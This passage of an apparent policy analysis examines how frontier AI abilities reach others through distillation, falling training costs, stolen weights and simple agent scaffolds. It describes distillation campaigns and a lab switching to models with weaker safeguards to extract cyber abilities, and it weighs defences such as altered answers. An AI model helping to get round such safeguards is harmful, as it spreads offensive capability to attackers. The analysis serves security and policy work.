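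The claim that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made about Kimi K3 is more important, because K3 came so close to the frontier. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thought that Fable 5 had probably come too late to be used in training either K3 or GLM-5.2, since it was released only five weeks before K3. Anthropic, which has the logs, included only one distillation case involving Fable in its September report, and it attributed the attempt on Fable to Z.ai.

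Lambert concluded that distillation was becoming less important, mainly because of the stage of training at which it helps. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on good examples, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Distilled records are useful mostly for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has to run on the student model's own attempts, and it accounts for a growing share of the final performance.

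In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra distils from other models, likewise argued that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek had shown this early on, when it trained a precursor of R1 to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples to copy. The process was less efficient and the result a little odd, but it worked. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American ones do. Beren suspected that they distil mainly because it is much cheaper.

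Distillation can fix a weakness of reinforcement learning. A model that never succeeds at a task has no successful attempts to learn from, but a few thousand good examples from a teacher can raise its success rate above zero, and reinforcement learning can then take over. This makes distillation most valuable for abilities that the student lacks entirely. Lambert gave the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories were far ahead. So even if distillation has little effect on the average lag, it may matter a good deal in the months after a closed model gains a new ability, when a services-only window for that ability would be open.

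Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February for Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150–400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. He thought that many could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but that judgement is out of date now that Anthropic has counted 12.1 million in two weeks. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens. Distillation can work with far fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek used only about 4 billion when it distilled R1 into a set of smaller models.

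Results from those smaller models also show that a small model cannot acquire all of a large one's abilities, however good the examples are. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the computing power such companies need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It based this on patchy evidence, such as a finding that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI expected larger savings for narrow abilities.

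A several-fold saving in computing power could save a laboratory months in catching up. Suppose the computing power needed to match the frontier with fixed methods grows tenfold a year. A threefold saving then equals log 3 / log 10, or 0.48, of a year's growth. That is nearly six months, longer than the average lag of four months that Epoch AI estimates. No source has tested this inference, and the figure is probably too high because it assumes that the companies differ only in computing power and that a laboratory without access to Claude would find no substitute.

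Most of the catching up came before the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap widened while several were under way. In SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 at the latest, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and most of the others from late 2025. This timing counts against distillation as the explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened further without it. SCSP also cautioned that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the Chinese gains came from engineering and how much from distillation.

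Measuring distillation's contribution properly would require training the same model twice, with and without distilled data, and comparing how long each took to reach a given level. Nobody appears to have done this at the scale of Kimi K3. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert attributed the open laboratories' ability to keep pace on established benchmarks to abundant talent and sufficient computing power, and called distillation helpful but "not a panacea". His explanation fits the evidence better than the agencies' account does. Distillation probably shortens the lag, particularly for new abilities, but these laboratories would most likely stay within a year of the frontier without it.

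### Defences and their costs

Closed companies can try to detect and stop distillation. A single request for data-analysis code looks innocent, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. Anthropic trains classifiers to spot such patterns, bans the accounts, asks suspicious customers to verify their identity and shares what it learns with other companies. The agencies recommended similar measures. Lambert thought fully restricting distillation through so many scattered accounts was close to impossible.

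A company can also make each answer less useful for training another model. The reasoning is an obvious part to hold back because it sets out the steps between question and answer. Closed companies now often hide it or show only a summary. But Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models trained on commercial models' summaries still gained some ability.

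A stronger measure is to alter the answers themselves. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. Let *v* be how much a particular answer would help the student. The teacher's best defence, within a limit on how far it may depart from its normal behaviour, is to multiply the normal probability of each answer by e^(−λ*v*), so that the most instructive answers become rarer. The student's best reply is to give each answer it receives a weight of e^(η*v*) in training. The numbers λ and η express how strongly each side acts. Combining the two steps gives

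effective training data ∝ normal answers × e^((η − λ)*v*).

If the student can favour instructive answers as strongly as the teacher suppresses them, η equals λ and the defence cancels out. Real students do worse because they have to estimate *v* and can only reweight answers they received. Even so, when Allouah and colleagues let students reweight answers, the students' accuracy against the best existing defences rose by roughly half. Those defences had looked much stronger in tests against students that weighted every answer equally.

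Altered answers are also worse for honest customers. One low-value answer in the experiments starts on a problem about a spaceship and then keeps repeating the word "raiding". A company could reserve altered answers for suspected distillers, as the agencies proposed, but it would first have to identify them. The surest commercial defence would be to stop selling direct access and offer the model only inside the company's own products. Lambert doubted that any leading laboratory would do this soon, because customers regard direct access as a basic part of the offer.

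### If the best model is not for sale

Withholding a model from the public seems to protect it from distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use. Models on sale attract imitators very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that delays a release by six months therefore delays distillation from that model by about as long.

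But imitators can use other teacher models. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and Anthropic saw Z.ai's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. According to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability. By then, nearly six months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, roughly the usual lag for open-weight models in cyber. The case shows that a laboratory can get close to a withheld model's abilities without access to it. Z.ai might have caught up sooner with Mythos as a teacher, but we can't tell from one case how much sooner.

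Withholding a model seems to deprive imitators only of what they could learn from it but not from the best model on sale. If Anthropic withholds a model and a competitor sells one nearly as good, imitators lose very little. The policy would work well only if all the leading companies took part. This is an inference that no source has tested.

A model trained on another model's answers can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalled a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributed largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He also reported that builders of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that smaller models often work better. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* asks whether a gated or delayed release of models like Mythos would change things, and answers "Not really". It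 predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

### If companies sold only bounded services

In a services-only period, customers would receive finished results without seeing the closed agent at work. A programming service might return a repaired file without the forty steps of searching and testing behind it. Imitators want records of those steps. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February targeted agent behaviour, among other things, and Alibaba's later campaign concentrated on agentic work, programming and long tasks. Services would probably give imitators fewer such records, but no source reports a test of how much this would slow them down.

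Lambert thought that a teacher model's replies would be very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them, which gives some reason to hope that withholding the reasoning would hinder distillation. But finished work, such as a repaired file or a translated contract, still reveals much of the skill that went into it. Allouah and colleagues warned that in principle a competitor can build training data from any interface that shows what a model can do, including one that only gives feedback on proposed solutions.

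A customer could also assemble an agent's record from a bounded service one piece at a time. Someone with a broken program could send the latest error message, ask what to try next, follow the advice and return with the new error message. Each request would be bounded, but after forty of them the customer would have a record much like an agent's. The provider could watch for this pattern, although honest programmers also work this way.

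The student would not necessarily need examples of the exact behaviour. Anthropic reported from its own experiments that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the student learns general reasoning. If agent skills spread in the same way, training on records from services would give the student some of the skills an agent needs, and reinforcement learning on its own attempts could add much of the rest.

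Open-weight models would still be available as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. Anyone can run a published model as an agent and record every step, including its full output probabilities. A switch to services could therefore withhold only agent records that are better than the ones open-weight models can already produce.

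If companies made the switch and withdrew their agents, they would shut out imitators but also lose a way to improve their models. Lambert thought that closed laboratories' clearest technical advantage over open ones came from people using products such as Claude Code for real work, because the companies can feed what they learn back into training.

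## How falling costs let others reach the same ability

Even if the leading developers publish no weights, nobody steals any, and nobody trains a model on their answers, other developers could still train a comparable model from scratch, and the cost of doing so falls every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to introduce a general account of who benefits as training gets cheaper.

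### Access and performance

Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve, so each dollar buys more calculations. For AI chips, that number doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Training methods also improve, so it takes fewer calculations to reach the same result. In image recognition, the number halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training, the performance of the resulting model is

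p = f_a(f_h(*i*)),

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance.

As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before. They call this the performance effect. In their example, a leading developer is the first to train a model with some new ability. Later an ordinary company can afford to train one too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the leading developer's models can do a good deal more.

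The access effect eventually ends any services-only period, because someone who wants to build an agent will be able to afford the model they need. The performance effect helps services keep a lead, for example in finding software flaws.

The leading developer's advantage shrinks if the ability has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a rich company can do hardly any better at this than a hobbyist. Even near a ceiling, the leader can run many more copies of its model, but this may not be enough to counter misuse of weaker models where attack is much easier than defence. For example, a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

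### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose that the first model with some ability costs *C* to train, and that the cost of training another one like it falls *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. A follower with a budget of *B* can afford it once this has fallen to *B*, which takes

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

If the first model cost $1 billion and the follower has $10 million, the cost has to fall 100-fold. That takes about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and two years if *g* is 10.

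In its *Capabilities index*, Epoch AI recently compared frontier models' scores with the computing power used to train them, and estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about six each year. With *g* at 6, the follower waits 2.6 years. If the number of calculations chips perform per dollar also keeps doubling every two years, *g* rises to about 8.5 and the wait falls to 2.2 years. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that followers' costs may fall much faster.

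The table gives the wait for an ability that first cost $1 billion.

| Follower's budget | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | None | None | None |
| $500 million | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

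High costs give almost no protection against a large company or wealthy government that can match the leader's budget, because it does not have to wait for costs to fall. It still needs time to get the chips, hire people who know how to use them and run the training, but it could start before the leader had finished.

The lag of open-weight models provides a rough check on the formula. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as Z.ai on computing in 2025. If their training budgets differed by a factor of ten, Z.ai would need 15 months to catch up at *g* = 6, but GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. Closing a tenfold gap in six months would require *g* = 100. Part of the explanation must be that Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers, so total spending exaggerates the difference in training budgets. Distillation probably helped Z.ai as well. Without copying,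 *g* would be lower than this comparison implies, though it could still be well above six for a competent laboratory.

The leaders' spending also grows, which lengthens the wait for a follower on a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year. If the cost of training a leading model rose at the same rate, an ability that first appeared a year from now would at first cost $4 billion, and a group with $10 million would wait 3.3 years for it at *g* = 6. The group's wait for the newest abilities would grow by about nine months every year.

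For a small group, training from scratch is by far the slowest route. Someone with $10 million might wait two years or more, while open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within about two to seven months. A well-funded laboratory that publishes its weights saves such a group most of that wait and the cost of training.

### How cheaper methods spread

All this assumes that followers know the improved methods, which leading companies have become more secretive about. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it announced the model in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then efficiency gains spread mainly through employees who changed companies. An engineer who moves to a competitor knows which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed. An agreement to sell only services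 would not prevent employees from taking this knowledge to competitors.

Other laboratories also publish their methods. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* credits changes in the model's design, training and data with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that the weights came with a detailed technical report and three of Moonshot's training tools. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts six openly licensed software packages in all, including the platform on which Moonshot trained the model to act as an agent by having it practise in isolated virtual computers.

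A competitor could use such tools to train its own agent without using Kimi K3's weights. So the access effect would continue if a rule stopped Moonshot from publishing weights but not papers or software. Published methods are less useful to a small group, because large training runs also need experienced engineers. The formula leaves out those engineers' salaries and the cost of their failed experiments.

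### The cost of running a model

Someone who has trained or downloaded a model still has to pay to run it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and estimated that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

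Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. They drop at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Some of the early fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins, which would not make the model cheaper to run on one's own chips.

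Estimates also vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article doubted that the cost of finished, open-ended work was falling nearly as fast, because that cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking. This objection applies particularly to agents, which may work for hours on one job.

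Some agent work is already so cheap that further price falls hardly matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, such an attack would cost about $77 after one year, but a criminal who expects to steal $50,000 would already pay $1,000.

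In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that falling costs make open-weight models less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too. This is persuasive as an argument about competition for customers, and cheaper services also help defenders. But cheaper closed models do not preserve a services-only period, because a person who wants to build an agent only needs an open-weight model that is good enough and affordable, even if a closed model would be better value.

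### From a gaming card to Kimi K3

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, a finding it repeated in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. According to a copy of the original text on Longterm Wiki, the lag was six to twelve months for models of up to about 40 billion parameters running on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. In the same text, Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

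The best open-weight models are much too big for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times as many as a 40-billion-parameter model. Moonshot stores most of them at four bits each, or half a byte, so the weights take up about

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1.41 terabytes, just enough for Kimi K3's weights at four bits each. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* notes that some parts of the model are not compressed to four bits, so the real file is larger. The chips also need memory for the text that each agent is working on, which can run to a million tokens. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips.

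Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. But the selection changes from one token to the next, so all the weights have to be quickly accessible. A user willing to wait much longer for answers could keep some of the weights in slower, cheaper memory, but the delays would badly hamper an agent that has to read, write and retry for hours.

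AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so ten would cost a few hundred thousand dollars and 64 over a million, not counting networking or electricity. People with less money can rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. Moonshot itself charges $3 per million tokens for new input and $15 per million for output. But a hosting company can monitor its customers, as a closed model's developer can.

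### How many agents different actors could run

Someone with ten chips can download the same model as someone with 100,000, but the person with more chips can do more work with it. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark gives an idea of the difference. NVIDIA says it replays recorded coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once while still responding fast enough. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA's recent GB300 system ran 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

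The hardware in the next table is illustrative. The estimates for Kimi K3 assume that the number of agents is inversely proportional to the model's total size. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts DeepSeek's model at 1.6 trillion parameters, which makes Kimi K3 1.75 times as large. This assumption is crude because speed also depends on how many parameters a model uses at a time.

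| Actor | Hardware | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 16 H200 chips | 22 | 13 |
| Company | 1,000 GB300 chips | 57,500 | 33,000 |
| Laboratory | 100,000 GB300 chips | 5.75 million | 3.3 million |

The small group has far fewer chips than Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so 13 is probably optimistic.

A laboratory would want to run its own best models, which need more hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's most capable models, the same chips could supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs nonstop works about 4.2 times as many hours as someone on a 40-hour week, so this equals 33 to 167 million agents. One agent on a top model therefore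 needs as much hardware as 11 to 57 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The laboratory in the table could run 100,000 to 500,000 agents on a top model, which is still thousands of times as many agents as the small group can run.

Real laboratories may already be larger than this. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

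The difference in the number of agents does little to keep a services-only window open, because a single agent is enough to close it. One agent may also be enough to break into one hospital. Limited hardware does more to protect a service lead, because a small group would struggle to attack ten thousand hospitals at once or carry out a large research programme, and defenders with a laboratory's hardware could search far more software for flaws.

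### The supply of chips

Even a well-funded newcomer may have trouble buying enough chips. Li and Bye identify the bottleneck in production as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents is growing nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. But Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. A newcomer must compete for chips with companies such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If shortages push up prices, costs will fall more slowly than the formula assumes.

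The chips are also unevenly distributed between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Chinese laboratories have still produced models within months of the frontier, so a shortage of chips may limit how many agents they can run more than what each agent can do.

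American export controls are one reason for the imbalance, but some chips get past them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 100,000 chips, as many as the laboratory in the table has.

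## Leaked and stolen model weights

Someone who obtains a closed model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, studies how developers could prevent this. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the design of its network, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

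### Why weights are hard to guard

A copy of a weights file works as well as the original. A thief who copies the file leaves the developer's version in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

Companies also need the weights in many places. RAND distinguishes five settings: training the model, researching and adjusting it, running it for the company's own staff, running it for customers, and installing it at another organisation to run independently. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said some weights are still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected laboratories to confine them increasingly to data centres.

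A services-only period would not remove this exposure. Hospitals using a service to check their software would need to connect to it, so the developer would have to keep the weights on machines with some connection to the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Many of those machines belong to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that weights can be no more secure than the companies that provide the computers. Its author read Anthropic's safety policy as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, including teams at those providers, and doubted that Anthropic could.

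RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about how many employees should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on cutting the number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. As a partial solution, RAND suggested having employees work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

The size of a model's weights gives defenders some help, because large files take longer to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would take 16 days to send over a connection limited to one megabyte per second. But a busy service that sends its customers a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, needs a limit of at least four megabytes per second, which would be enough to send out the weights in four days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely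 useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

### Leaks and thefts so far

A public leak immediately turns a closed model into an open-weight one, and defenders find out at about the same time as everyone else. A secret theft gives the model to one actor, who has good reason to keep quiet, since publishing the weights would give away the advantage and alert the developer. The services-only period would then have ended for that actor alone, though the thief could later sell the weights or have them stolen.

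The two best-known cases are public leaks. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and in March 2023 someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" circulated online, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a leaked version of one of the company's models. He blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. RAND was cautious about how much these cases show, and counted at least one leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

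No laboratory or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a less serious breach, in which a group including one of Anthropic's outside contractors had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release, though not for cyberattacks. In what may be the same case, Anthropic later reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

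A thief can also steal knowledge of how to build a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. This knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The thief still has to train a model, but at a lower cost.

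The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies work at both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is his personal estimate, and a spy on the staff would not necessarily have access to the weights.

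### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or not aiming at a particular target |
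| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The protections become much more demanding at the higher security levels. RAND's example systems for SL3, SL4 and SL5 have two, four and eight independent layers of security, respectively. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, and strict rules stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

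SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the attacking state gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. The world's most capable AI model would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation while nobody else could build an agent of the same ability. Maintaining a services-only period against such a state would therefore require SL5.

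RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of a detailed standard, but its publication does not mean any laboratory meets it. The experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

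### Where the laboratories stand

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts the leading companies broadly at SL3.

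Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report from August acknowledges that its current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that use previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer can stop such attackers.

Both companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Anthropic has also set a goal of starting ambitious research projects to achieve "unprecedented levels of security". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this is a public goal rather than a hard commitment.

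Competition discourages companies from going further. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports Rosen saying that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". A requirement on all of them would reduce the competitive disadvantage for any one company, but it would not bind laboratories in other countries.

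### Theft as a yearly probability

A thief gets the stolen model with no lag and, if it is unreleased, can even get ahead of the public frontier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks than the company's other models.

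The thief does not automatically get the next model, so the lag starts to grow again as the developer improves its models. But the stolen model can help with research, and it gives the thief access to full output probabilities, which make distillation more effective.

Nobody can predict the date of a theft, so it makes little sense to add a fixed number of months for it to an estimate of the window. It is better to give theft a probability for each year. If that probability is *p* and stays the same, the chance of at least one theft within *t* years is

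1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

If the chance of theft is 10% a year, the chance that nobody steals the weights in three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the chance of at least one theft is 27%. The 10% is an illustration, and the next table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Yearly chance of theft | Within 6 months | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 27% | 65% |
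| 30% | 16% | 66% | 97% |

Theft matters little to a window that would close in six months anyway, because open-weight models would usually catch up before a theft happened. For an actor with a 10% chance of stealing the weights each year, theft shortens such a window by only about five days on average. Theft matters much more if rules or agreements close the other routes. A window that would otherwise last ten years would last 6.2 years on average for the same actor.

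When more laboratories have models of the same ability, thieves have more places to steal one from. If three laboratories each face a 10% yearly risk of theft and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27% in the first year and 61% within three years. These chances would be somewhat lower if the laboratories shared weaknesses, such as a common supplier, because thefts would then tend to happen together.

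The yearly probability also depends on how often attackers try. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation, and it noted that the total chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If *n* independent attempts a year each succeed with probability *s*, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If attackers try to steal a model's weights twice in a year, with a 5% chance of success each time, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is just under 10%. If a system stops four attempts out of five, an attacker who tries five times in a year has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is only partly true because attackers learn from failure and defenders repair the weaknesses they discover.

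The public record does little to narrow the range. Suppose the public learns of one theft in five. Two years without a publicly known theft would then be 96% likely if the true yearly probability of theft were 10%, and still 81% likely if it were 50%. Such a record would therefore favor the lower figure only slightly.

The right value for *p* also depends on the attacker. If a laboratory really is at SL3, a criminal group's chance of stealing the weights may be low, while a leading state's could be far above 10%. A state's chance may also rise as models become more valuable. In the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. That would give foreign governments a strong reason to make these companies top-priority targets if they had not already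 done so.

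## Turning a downloaded model into an agent

Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs a scaffold to carry out what the model proposes. A scaffold can be a very short program, and good ones are free. Skill at long tasks is harder to add because it comes from training, but the leading open-weight models already have a good deal of it when their developers publish them.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent works. Its example is a request to add a diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

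1. **Goal.** The user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The agent software combines this with general instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model.
2. **Proposed action.** The model replies with a request to run a command that displays the README.
3. **Tool call.** The software runs the command on the user's computer.
4. **Result.** The software adds the model's request and the text of the README to the end of the record.
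5. **Next step.** The software sends the whole record back to the model, which proposes another action, such as editing the file.
6. **Stop.** Eventually the model replies with a message to the user and no further request, and the software hands control back.

If the software stopped after step 2 and showed the user the reply, the same weights would be providing a bounded service. The user could run the command, paste in the result and ask what to do next. An agent does this without the user, and the part that makes the difference fits in a few lines:

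```
record = instructions + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(record)
    if reply contains no command: stop
    result = run(command in reply)
    record = record + reply + result
```

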